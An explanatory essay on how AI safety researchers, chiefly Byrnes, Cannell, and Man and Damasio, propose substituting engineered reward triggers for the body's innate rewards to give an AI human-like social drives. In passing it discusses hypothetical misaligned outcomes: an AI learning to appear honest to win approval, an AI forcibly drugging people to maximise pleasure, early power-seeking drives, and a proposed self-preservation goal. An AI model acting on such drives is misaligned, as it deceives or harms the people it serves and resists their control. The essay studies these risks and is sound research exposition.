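# Replacing the body's reward triggers in an AI without a body

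## How the body triggers human rewards, and what an AI without a body lacks

Humans are born with likes and dislikes fixed by their genes. Milk tastes good, a pinprick hurts, and cold skin is unpleasant. Neuroscientists call these reactions primary or innate rewards. Each has a trigger, an event that sets it off. Most triggers occur in the gut, mouth or skin, or come from other people through the eyes and ears.

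An AI program on a server has inputs and outputs but no physiology to keep within limits. Some AI safety researchers still want to give such programs rewards modelled on human ones, hoping that concern for other people would develop from them, as it does in most children. The researchers would need engineered signals (substitute triggers) to replace the body's. Nobody yet knows whether good substitutes exist, or whether a system trained with them would develop the same lasting preferences and concerns (downstream values) as people do.

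### Reward functions and innate rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a score rather than from worked examples. The program acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts its behaviour toward whatever earned high numbers. The rule that turns a situation into that number is the reward function. Since many rewards arrive late, the program also learns a value *V* for each situation, its estimate of the reward still to come. In the simplest version it computes an error at every step:

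δ = *r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(present situation)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and *V* for the present situation goes up. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much as if they signaled δ. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, describes this link as one of the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience.

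A programmer writes a program's reward function, but in a brain, some part of the brain itself must compute *r*. In *Two Subsystems*, part of an online series on brain-like AI (last revised in 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, proposes dividing the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. He thinks its output is no better than noise at first and becomes useful only through learning. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn in this way. It contains hardwired reflexes and the rules for innate reward, and it sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem.

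On this account, each subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead because such a shape is often a bird. The genes cannot attach that reflex to cells in the visual cortex, because what the mouse has seen determines which cells, if any, come to respond to dark shapes. So the brainstem has a cruder visual system, the superior colliculus, with a detector for these shapes wired in from birth.

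Other scientists would reject the division. In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, Byrnes himself lists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Joshua Tenenbaum as likely opponents, because they belong to traditions that credit the cortex with innate machinery for particular kinds of thought. He also says that he finds it hard to tell how mainstream his hypothesis is, and that most of his confidence comes from how well it has explained other things. That is weak evidence, though not worthless. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist writing in the magazine Asterisk, cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes would predict elaborate innate wiring in those regions, but the finding does not rule out innate wiring in the cortex as well.

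The dispute is about whether innate rewards are most of what genes contribute to human motives, not whether such rewards exist. If the cortex also comes with ready-made social concepts, an engineer who copied every innate reward would still be missing part of what produces human motives.

### Sugar on the tongue of a hungry child

When a hungry child eats a spoonful of something sweet, four things happen in sequence that show the body's role in reward. Most of the evidence for the second and third comes from mice, so the sequence is a composite that no one has observed in full in a child.

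The body senses sugar with a pair of receptor proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, in taste bud cells, and the signal travels to the brainstem (*Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger*). Babies don't have to be taught to like it. Newborns make more "liking" faces at sugar solution than at water or bitter solutions (*The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*). Jacob Steiner first described these expressions in infants in the early 1970s, and researchers have since found matching ones in other mammals, including rats, horses and orangutans (*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*).

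The body's internal state scales the reward signal, so sugar is more rewarding to a hungry animal. In *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification*, Fu, Iwai and colleagues (2019) counted how many times mice licked a sugar solution in ten seconds. At a high concentration, fed and fasted mice licked about equally. At a third of that concentration, the fasted mice showed the stronger preference. Activating AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that fasting normally activates, produced the same shift without fasting. Recordings from the taste nerves showed no change, so hunger acts after the tongue has detected the sugar. This is encouraging for an engineer because, in mice at least, the sensor and the scaling are separate parts.

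"Scaling" is a simplification, because the body's state can change a signal's sign as well as its size. *Acetic acid activates distinct taste pathways in Drosophila* reports that hunger turns the taste of acetic acid from repellent to attractive in fruit flies.

**The valence signal for learning.** Valence is how good or bad something is for the learner. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) found that activating the hunger neurons in mice did not by itself raise dopamine levels, but it did raise the dopamine response to food. The response to a plastic tube did not grow, and the response to cocaine shrank. Silencing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared made the mice eat less over the following half hour, but silencing them from the tenth to the fifteenth minute had no effect.

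Those experiments show dopamine driving a meal, but they don't show learning. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, experimenters stimulated the hunger neurons of mice before offering a particular food, and a single pairing was enough to teach the mice to overeat that food later.

After enough spoonfuls of honey, the child perks up at the sight of the jar, and later at the word "honey". Marblestone explains how this could work under Byrnes's theory, through learned predictors that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Each predictor receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as the reaction to sweetness. When the reaction occurs or fails to occur, the predictor strengthens the inputs that helped it predict correctly and weakens the rest. Eventually, a thought about honey is enough to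 activate the predictor.

Bacharach and colleagues found that, with the hunger neurons switched on, a new chocolate-flavoured pellet produced only a modest dopamine response in mice on first exposure and a much larger one once they had experience of it. Learning may explain the increase, but mice are also wary of unfamiliar food, and the wariness may simply have worn off. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* notes that in fasted mice the hunger neurons quieten at the first cues of food, well before the animal is full. Predictions therefore seem to feed back into the hunger signal, which makes the four stages more of a loop than a sequence.

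A reinforcement learning program already has working versions of the last two stages: a reward number that drives learning and a value estimate that predicts that number. An AI without a body lacks parts of the earlier stages, in some cases the sensor and in many more the bodily state that the sensor would measure.

### Which triggers need a body, and where

Hunger needs a body at both early stages. The brain senses hunger through interoception, the monitoring of the body's own condition. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* explains that hunger neurons respond to low glucose and to hormones such as leptin and ghrelin. Copying hunger would also involve more than rewarding eating, since Byrnes describes the same neurons as producing the sensation of hunger, reducing fertility and growth, and dulling pain.

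Pain requires tissue that can be damaged, so an AI without a body lacks the sensor for it. The body also affects how strong pain is. Hunger reduces pain, and so does sugar, enough that clinicians give infants a 24% sugar solution before injections. A damage alarm for an AI would be easy to build, but it would have none of these connections unless someone added them.

The first stage of taste looks easier to replace, since a chemical detector for sugar is ordinary engineering. The second stage is harder because an AI has no energy store for sugar to refill. Experiments that separate sweetness from calories help show how much that matters.

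Pressure sensors could give an AI a surface that detects touch, but the same contact can be part of an attack or a game. In Byrnes's account of laughter, which Marblestone summarises, an innate circuit responds when there are mild signs of danger, such as a poke or a tickle, and no other reason for alarm. Telling an attack from a game also requires judging whether the situation is safe, and it is not obvious what safety would mean for a system that nothing can injure.

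An AI without a body can still sense faces through a camera. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces, though the evidence for an innate face detector is disputed. Social rewards may also depend on an internal state. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterwards. A simple timer could imitate part of this effect in an AI.

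An AI without a body can detect voices with a microphone, and Byrnes lists the sound of screaming among the cues that trigger a hardwired reaction. At the sensing stage, the screamer's body matters more than the listener's. The listener's body may matter later, because the circuit Byrnes proposes for social rewards reuses the listener's learned reactions to things like pain.

### Why the genes cannot simply reward "my friend is happy"

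Sweetness is an easy case because a fixed receptor detects it. A friend's happiness is harder because the body has no receptor for it, so the brain has to represent it as a thought, using concepts it has learned.

Byrnes calls the difficulty a symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning of their own, not just the meaning people give them. He gave the example of someone who knows no Chinese using a Chinese-only dictionary. They can look up a word, then every word in its definition, and find only more Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad raised this problem only for symbolic AI, which is built from explicit rules and symbols, and that he thought it could be solved.

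In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes treats symbol grounding as a problem of wiring more than meaning. In his example, an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid, and it stings. For that to happen, the pattern of firing in his cortex that represents Rita and what she implied has to reach an innate circuit that responds to being liked or disliked. But he learned every concept involved during his own lifetime, and none of them has a label that his genes could refer to. The genes cannot specify a connection from the neurons that represent Rita's low opinion, because nobody could predict which neurons those would be.

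Learning doesn't explain the connection either, because the brain needs a correct answer to train against, and we would still have to explain where that answer comes from.

A crude sensor plus a learned predictor can sometimes provide a reward trigger. Young geese follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a simple image check in the brainstem finds something roughly mother-like and trains a predictor on its exact appearance, after which the training stops permanently. He offers this as practice in thinking about such circuits and does not claim that it is established. It fits the well-known cases of goslings attaching themselves to boots and boxes, since a loose innate check would accept those objects too, although in nature the object that passes is nearly always the mother.

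Songbirds provide firmer evidence that something learned can trigger an innate kind of reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note matches the memory better than expected. Genes could not encode that particular song, but they seem to make matching the remembered song rewarding.

Byrnes concedes that social instincts are hard to explain if the cortex learns from scratch, and that a critic, especially one who already believes in innate social concepts, could take this as evidence that it does not. The problem remains for AI either way, because a network trained from random weights begins with no labelled concepts. Engineers, unlike genes, can look inside the trained network for the right concept and attach a reward to it. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough, partly because there would be millions of entries to check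 and the system would keep changing as it learned.

### Selecting human rewards rather than copying them

The 2024 roadmap gives the fullest account of the idea of putting human rewards into machines. Mineault and colleagues propose to infer the reward functions that the brain implements, then "screen them and implement relevant ones", leaving out the parts that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. They say that alignment does not require an exact replica of human reward. Humans fight wars and favour their own groups, and the roadmap suggests that an AI with somewhat different values, in a role that complements ours, might conflict less with people than one that competes for the same place. Byrnes similarly proposes working out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, editing them, and installing them in an AI.

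Inferring the rewards is itself a large job. The roadmap lists three routes: tracing the wiring that feeds the dopamine system, working backwards from recorded prediction errors to the rewards that produced them, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. All three are difficult because human reward has many components, shifts with the state of the body and changes over a lifetime. The social rewards, which matter most for safety, are among the least understood.

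Mineault and colleagues like reward functions as a target because they consider them independent of any particular implementation, so engineers could transplant them directly into an artificial system. A further difficulty, which gets less attention in their roadmap, is that the rule for computing reward may well transfer, but its inputs do not, or at least not automatically. They imagine an AI with drives like the body's that would find each additional paperclip less rewarding and so would stop before it turned the world into paperclips. In an animal, the reward falls because food or water has met a need. A machine has no such need, so someone has to decide what would make its reward fall.

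A substitute trigger therefore has to answer three questions:

1. Does it fire in the right situations? A detector for happy faces that also responds to photographs has the gosling's problem with boots.
2. Does it produce the same immediate valuation? A fixed bonus for sugar would miss the difference between a hungry child and a full one, even if it arrived at exactly the right moments.
3. Does it lead to the same downstream values? A system rewarded for happy faces might come to care about people, or it might come to care about faces.

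The third question matters most for safety and is the hardest to check, because its answer appears only after a great deal of learning. Even in animals, Mineault and colleagues consider it an open question how learned rewards develop from innate ones.

There are three main proposals for replacing the body's reward triggers in an AI. The first replaces the sensors and keeps the rest of the circuit, using cameras, microphones or text to supply what eyes, ears and skin supply in a person. The second simulates bodily needs by giving the system internal quantities that it must keep near a set point, so that its rewards can come from meeting those needs. The third trains the AI on the responses of humans, whose bodies already respond to the right things.

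## Replacing the sensor and keeping the rest of the circuit

Replacing the sensor requires less new engineering than simulating bodily needs or collecting human responses. When a child sees a parent's face, light reaches the retina, which sends a signal that activates a circuit in the brainstem. The later steps depend on that signal, whatever produced it. If a camera and an ordinary image classifier sent the same signal at the same moments, everything after the sensor should run as before. The mouse experiments offer some support, because hunger changed how much the mice wanted sugar without changing the signal in their taste nerves.

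The replacement sensor might even be better than the original. Byrnes describes the brain's innate visual detectors as picking out fairly simple patterns of blobs and motion, far below the standard of modern image classifiers. A circuit that evolved to use rough input ought to cope with cleaner input. In his account, the circuit also responds to faces, gait, voices and touch, so an AI with a camera and a microphone but no skin would lack only some of the inputs.

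Byrnes sets out the circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he posted in 2024 and revised as a preprint in May 2026. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he considers how to build it into a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that learns by reinforcement, using algorithms like those of the human cortex and whatever reward function its programmers choose. Today's language models are a different case, since they still get most of their power from imitation, as Byrnes argued in another post that July.

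He says he is less confident in the later steps of his argument. He has no doubts about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and he feels fairly good about the role he gives to attention. He calls the particular social drives he builds from these parts speculative, and oversimplified at best. Marblestone, in Asterisk, agrees that some of the most relevant insights for AI alignment will come from studying how the brain's steering system teaches its learning system, but he endorses the general approach more than this circuit.

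### How the circuit reads another person's feelings

The circuit starts with person detectors, innate checks for another human's face, walk, voice or touch. Byrnes infers that they must exist because nearly all animals behave differently toward their own species, for example when they mate, fight or raise young. Any detector can switch on a flag in the Steering Subsystem that he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). His best guess is that the flag is a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He suggests that experimenters look for it by first locating the face detector, if there is one, then tracing its outputs and studying each target.

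A detector works only while another person is present, but people also react to a letter from an absent friend. Learned predictors can turn the flag on in such cases, much as they let the word "honey" trigger a child's reaction to sweetness. When a predictor responds to a name or to footsteps on the stairs, its output turns the flag on just as a detector would. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" and compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

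The predictor learns from whatever is in mind when the flag comes on, and that may be the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs past. Without some safeguard, the brain would learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift. He proposes involuntary attention as the safeguard. The brainstem turns the eyes toward the spider and forces the cortex to think about it, and the predictor learns only then. When the person goes back to daydreaming, the predictor still produces output, but its learning rate is zero. The Steering Subsystem can't read what the predictor has learned, but it can direct what the predictor attends to and switch its learning on and off.

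Byrnes uses the same two controls to explain how one person reads another's feelings. His example is Zoe, a tyrannical boss. In her employee's brain, two learned predictors predict the same reaction, physiological arousal, the keyed-up state that widens the pupils. One works from what the employee sees. It learns that conversations with Zoe tend to be stressful, so it fires when she approaches. The other works from the cortex's models of inner feelings, and it learns only while the employee is attending to his own body. It learns that when he consciously feels aroused, his body is in fact aroused. Byrnes thinks the brain needs to learn this, trivial as it sounds, because the conscious feeling is just one more unlabelled pattern in the cortex, and the predictor turns that pattern into a signal with a fixed meaning for the Steering Subsystem.

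When Zoe looks up, the flag comes on, and for a fraction of a second the employee's brain stops attending to signals from his own body. His models of inner feelings stop tracking what he feels and settle on whatever fits the rest of his thought, which is about Zoe. If she seems stressed, the pattern for stress becomes active, and the predictor that learned from his own arousal fires in response to hers. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the feeling as Zoe's. Learning stays off during this moment. Otherwise, the predictor could learn that Zoe's stress is a poor guide to the state of his own body and stop responding to it. This is why Byrnes does not expect empathy to arise by default.

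This involves much less than empathy in the usual sense. The employee needs only a learned association between Zoe and the concept of stress, and doesn't have to imagine himself in her position or feel her stress. The step also works only for feelings. The Steering Subsystem has variables for arousal, body temperature and goosebumps but none for saxophones, so it can do nothing if he imagines that Zoe is looking at one.

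Byrnes argues for the withdrawal of attention mostly on the grounds that the circuit needs something like it. He points out that people rarely notice gaps in attention that last a fraction of a second, so introspection can't confirm or refute the step. He doesn't know which chemical signals would carry it out, though he mentions acetylcholine and serotonin as candidates. Someone who accepts his learned predictors could still reject this step, but without it the circuit can't distinguish Zoe's feelings from the employee's.

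### From a feeling to a reward

Once the employee has read Zoe's stress, a friend-or-enemy setting in Byrnes's account determines whether that stress is good or bad for the employee. When the setting is "friend", the other person's pleasure has positive valence for the observer and their displeasure has negative valence, which produces compassion. When it is "enemy", the valences are reversed, which produces spite. Byrnes attributes the setting mostly to other social instincts. He raises the possibility that people drift toward "friend" if good things happen around them, so a hungry person would come to see someone who brings them food as more of a friend.

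Arousal then determines the size of the effect. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but a conversation with the boss feels more important, so the boss's mood has a larger effect.

A reader commenting on *Social drives 1*, Byrnes's 2025 follow-up on sympathy, objected that people can dislike a competitor and still admire his courage, and can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes ties the setting to whatever the observer is thinking about at the moment, so it can change when the observer stops thinking of a soldier as an enemy and starts thinking of him as a wounded man. The reader's cases would count heavily against the setting if it were a fixed label on each person. Tying it to the observer's current thought may answer the objection, but it also makes the circuit's output harder to predict.

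As an illustrative simplification, the whole circuit can stand as one multiplication:

reward = person detector × inferred feeling × friend setting × arousal

Byrnes gives no such numbers, and he describes a gate that is either open or shut, whereas this formula multiplies by the detector's output. He also thinks that very high arousal can make a situation unpleasant by itself, which a product like this one can't represent. The formula can still show where a substitute trigger would go wrong.

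Suppose a friend winces in front of an AI's camera. The person detector outputs 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inferred feeling is −0.6, where −1 is the worst and +1 the best. With a friend setting of +1 and arousal of 0.5, the reward is 0.9 × (−0.6) × 1 × 0.5 = −0.27, a mild penalty. The other rows of the table change only the detector's output.

| What the AI encounters | Person detector | Inferred feeling | Friend setting | Arousal | Reward |
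|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend wincing on camera | 0.9 | −0.6 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| A wincing cartoon face | 0.8 | −0.6 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.24 |
| A friend's unhappy email, detectors only | 0 | −0.6 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same email, with a learned predictor | 0.7 | −0.6 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.21 |

The cartoon gives the AI almost as large a penalty as the friend does. Experience might correct this. If the AI learned that nothing was at stake in a drawing, its arousal could be 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the penalty would shrink to −0.024, although the detector would be as wrong as before.

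The email is the more serious case. An AI could understand every word of it and still receive no reward signal, because an email contains no face or voice. A learned predictor fixes this if it has had correct answers to train on. A system that had only handled text would have none, because its face or voice detector would never have fired. For an AI to care about people who write emails, it would therefore need to see or hear people during part of its training, or programmers would have to supply the labels another way.

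### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes argues that this one circuit produces two rewards. Sympathy Reward comes from believing that a friend feels good, and it is negative if the friend feels bad. Approval Reward comes from believing that a friend feels good when thinking of oneself. In the employee's case, Sympathy Reward would make him want Zoe to be happy, and Approval Reward would make him want her to be happy with him.

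Byrnes argues that Approval Reward doesn't need an extra part to check whom Zoe is thinking about, because the circuit is most active when her feelings are likely to be about the employee. Eye contact is a strong trigger for person detectors, and when Zoe makes eye contact with the employee, she is almost certainly thinking about him. The same is true if she turns to face him while wearing sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey". Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. After many such encounters, the employee's brain has learned to value Zoe's good opinion of him more than her happiness in general.

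If this is right, an engineer has to copy the timing of the triggers as well as the triggers. A camera that tracked every face in a crowd would mostly record people who weren't thinking about the AI, so it should produce an AI with plenty of sympathy and little interest in approval. A chat window would produce an AI with little sympathy and a strong interest in approval, because almost everyone there is addressing the AI.

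Byrnes uses the same reasoning to explain differences between people. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly to eye contact should end up with a desire for admiration that is stronger than her compassion. He suggests that many autistic people are closer to the opposite pattern, because they respond readily to people at a distance and find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. These explanations fit, but a theory with several adjustable strengths can fit many personalities after the fact. He does predict that people with low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, will tend to have more drive for status relative to compassion, but he says he hasn't checked this.

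Experiments on animals are consistent with the circuit but can be explained without it. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats freed a trapped companion only if they were friendly toward it. He also suggests a simpler explanation, that perhaps rats squeak in a particular way when they're happy and other rats find the sound innately rewarding. An engineer could copy that arrangement with a microphone and a single rule, without representing the other rat's feelings. The resulting AI would want to hear happy squeaks, whether they came from a rat or a recording.

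Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward in an AI to create, to a first approximation, a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. A powerful AI with that desire alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward works against this, because in people it develops into pride, a self-image, and a habit of respecting norms and other people's preferences. Byrnes reasons that Sympathy Reward should work at some range of strengths between overriding everything else and having no effect, but he doesn't know where that range is.

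A reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's companion post on approval, doubted that Approval Reward explains norms as well as Byrnes claims. The reader argued that it could keep people enforcing an existing norm, but that some other motive must have started the practice. Byrnes accepted this as good pushback and suggested that social patterns first arise for non-social reasons, and people then come to approve of them. If so, the norms an AI came to respect would depend on what the people around it already approved of.

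### Where the body comes back in

The middle of the circuit is the awkward part for an engineer to replace. A classifier can replace the person detectors, but the predictor that detects Zoe's stress learned what stress is from the employee's own body. Byrnes counts pain, temperature and gentle touch among the bodily signals involved. An AI without a body has none of these, so even if a perfect face detector set a flag, the circuit would have no feeling to work with.

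*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* therefore begins its plan with emotion concepts, which need labels that code outside the learned model can use. One way to get the labels is to copy biology by giving the AI human-like emotions. The AI would form models of its emotions, and predictors would label those models as they do in a person. This option stays closest to the circuit, but it requires building the emotions first, which is much more than replacing a sensor.

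Alternatively, programmers could find the concepts and label them. An AI that watched people for long enough, on YouTube for instance, would form concepts for anger or embarrassment even if it had no feelings of its own, because those concepts help predict what people do next. Programmers would then search the trained network for them, as researchers already do in language models.

Programmers could also build the concepts by hand, much as evolutionary psychologists suppose the genome does. Byrnes suspects that this idea is incoherent. It is easy to list emotions but hard to connect each one to faces, tones of voice and all the situations in which it occurs, and an AI has to learn those connections.

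Byrnes leans tentatively toward finding and labelling, a shift of emphasis from his earlier doubts about looking inside a trained network. He still worries about how long programmers should go on updating the labels. All the options would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. He thinks a complete wiring diagram of a human brain might provide one, after much work to interpret it. In the meantime, he hopes to learn something from research on personality.

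Once the concepts have labels, the AI has to use them when it is attending to people. Byrnes sees no plausible alternative to copying the biology for this step, replacing the innate detectors with conventional face and speech detectors. He is sure that adequate detectors for human speech already exist. He would also make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding in itself. The innate detectors in humans seem to respond to appealing animals too, but he is inclined to tune the AI's detectors to people only and rely on the fact that most people want animals to be treated well, at least when it requires no sacrifice from them. Anyone who thinks animals matter regardless of what people want will find this a weak protection.

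The AI then needs experiences that trigger the circuit. Watching video can produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people on the screen are not reacting to the AI. For approval, Byrnes suggests ordinary conversation, in which a person asks the AI to solve a problem, the AI solves it, and the person says "great!".

Arousal also needs a substitute. In people, it is a bodily state that determines whose feelings affect them most. Byrnes once thought that people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from those with whom an interaction feels important, whether or not they admire them. He says programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval matters to an AI, which parents cannot do for their teenagers.

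Choosing whose approval matters doesn't settle what the AI will do to get it. Suppose it wants the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh will have expressed approval every time he approved, but not all of those occasions will have involved honesty. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to come across as honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how it comes across. The trigger would fire in the right situations, but the values the AI learned from it would still be wrong.

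The remedy he favours starts from a different innate reward, a strong dislike of being confused. An AI with this dislike might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then to take pride in being like them. He thinks his own scruples about honesty developed in roughly this way, which is suggestive but is only one man's account of himself. He admits that the scheme looks convoluted, that he doesn't fully understand the mechanism, and that he isn't sure it would work in an AI without human-like emotions. If it wouldn't, the labelling method he prefers could give such an AI sympathy but not the pride that is meant to keep it honest.

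### Leaving out spite

If the friend setting in the worked example were −1, the other person's pain would give the AI a reward of +0.27. Byrnes calls this Schadenfreude Reward. The enemy version of Approval Reward, which he calls Provocation Reward, makes people want to pick fights. He thinks an AI can and should do without both. An obvious way to remove them is to keep the friend setting always positive. He isn't worried that such an AI would fail to stand up to bullies, because he thinks sympathy for the victims and some practical reasoning would be enough.

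Byrnes is less sure about a side effect of leaving out spite. In the biological circuit, people recognise an emotion in others using predictors that learned from their own experience of it. An AI that had never felt spite might not recognise it, and might, for instance, mistake a gloating man for a cheerful one. He considers keeping spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training, or leaving it out and fixing the recognition problem by some method that doesn't copy biology.

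The side effect is a problem mainly for an AI that recognizes people's emotions by feeling them itself. If programmers found and labelled the concept of spite in a model that had learned from watching people, the AI's own lack of spite would matter much less. But for an AI that relies on its own feelings, the lack of spite is a small part of the problem. Without a body, it would also lack pain, hunger and nausea, and people in those states are often the ones who most need sympathy.

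### A crude detector that finds a better one

Jacob Cannell, who writes on brain-inspired AI, reached a similar design by another route. His *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes "correlation-guided proxy matching" to solve the same problem of connecting innate goals to learned concepts. Older parts of the brain contain simple innate approximations of concepts that the newer parts will later learn. Early in learning, the innate circuit and its learned counterpart tend to fire together, and the brain uses this correlation to connect them. The innate circuit then benefits from every improvement in the learned concept.

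Cannell thinks the connection has to form within a critical window and depends on early experience being close to what evolution prepared the animal for. Otherwise it can fail, as it does in goslings that follow boots.

Proxy matching resembles the first half of Byrnes's circuit, in which a crude detector trains a predictor on richer concepts. But Byrnes looks for a signal of what someone else feels, while Cannell looks for the part of the AI's model that represents what others are trying to achieve, and would make that the AI's own goal. Since an AI can learn such a model by watching what others do, Cannell's scheme doesn't rely on the AI having bodily feelings of its own, which is an advantage for an AI without a body.

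Cannell also proposes a shortcut, because he thinks copying all the innate signs of emotion that humans respond to is too complex. Researchers would train some early AIs in a simulated world, use interpretability tools to find the circuits that represent other agents' goals, prune those circuits, and install them as the innate detector in the next AI. Evolution could not take this shortcut because it had no way to copy a learned circuit from one brain into another. Researchers would still have to identify the right circuits in the early AIs without a detector to guide them, which is much the same task as Byrnes's labelling.

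Neither scheme fully explains why the learned concept should be better than the detector that found it. If a detector fires at both people and dolls, a predictor that matched it perfectly would fire at dolls too. The learned concept improves on the detector only if "person" is a more natural category for the learner than "person or doll". Cannell acknowledges that the design might need a carefully chosen network architecture to help with this. He also concedes that the AI would at first be driven to increase its own ability to influence the future, and that switching it to altruism could be tricky. He presents the design as a sketch that would need extensive testing.

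### Outside the human range

Byrnes warns against arguing that an AI with his circuit would be safe because people with the same drives are mostly decent, even if engineers built the circuit with good detectors and correct labels. The argument works only if the AI is within the human range in every respect, and he is confident that it won't be. He notes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that human social instincts have always come with a human body, a human culture, and growing up at human speed.

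The copy of the drives would be imperfect too. Byrnes thinks we can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. The AI might also have ten times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has room for, and he doesn't know how that would affect its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness among people, and even if there were one, he would hesitate to extrapolate it far beyond the human range.

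Engineers would then need a harder argument. They would have to work out how innate drives combine with experience to form moral intuitions, and use that knowledge to design an AI with the character they wanted. Byrnes says nobody has written the textbook for this yet. Inspecting the network and testing it in a sealed environment might add some evidence, but he doubts they would be enough on their own. The edits he recommends, such as removing the capacity for spite, add to the difficulty because no human population has grown up with such changes for engineers to study.

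## Giving the system bodily needs of its own

Byrnes's circuit can't learn without bodily feelings, which a camera can't supply. Supporters of the second proposal would therefore build simulated bodily needs into the system before adding the sensor.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) want machines to have a stake in their own condition, as animals do, including a "meta-goal" of self-preservation. A chess program tries to win because a programmer gave winning a score, and it is in no better condition after a win than after a loss. Food and warmth matter to an animal because it dies without them. Homeostasis is the process by which a body maintains the conditions it needs to survive. To give machines similar needs, Man and Damasio would use soft robotics, in which engineers build machines from flexible materials,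 some of which can detect damage or heal. They expect such a machine's basic goals and values to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020).

Byrnes agrees that an AI's concerns need a source. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says that if the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. But he pictures the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want, while Man and Damasio think its contents should depend on the machine's own condition.

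Part of their case is about engineering. A programmer could correct a fixed bonus for sugar to account for hunger, then add another correction for thirst, and so on for every state the body can be in. A system with real needs would get all these corrections from one rule, including corrections for situations nobody foresaw.

The other part is moral. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente, Man, Damasio and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise and perform emotions without having any, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. It concludes that "artificially vulnerable" AI is necessary to protect people. USC Dornsife, Damasio's college, explains that sociopaths feel little concern for the pain of others, while AI feels nothing at all, not even the fear for itself that restrains a sociopath. The comparison also weakens the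 proposal, because human sociopaths have bodies that hurt and starve like anyone else's. Vulnerability therefore cannot be enough to produce concern for others, even if it turns out to be necessary.

### Reward as movement toward a set point

Most theories of reinforcement learning take the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They describe that state as a list of quantities, such as glucose level and temperature, each with a set point. The drive *D* measures how far the whole list is from its set points:

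*D* = (sum of |set point − state|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The sum runs over all the quantities, and *n* and *m* are constants that shape the curve. The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so an event is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its set points and punishing if it moves the body away from them.

In an example with a single quantity, energy, and with *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal adds 2 units of energy.

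| Units below the set point | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

In the third row, the meal takes the agent from 1 unit below the set point to 1 unit above it, so it gains nothing. In the last row, the same meal is a punishment, so the agent doesn't need a separate rule against overeating.

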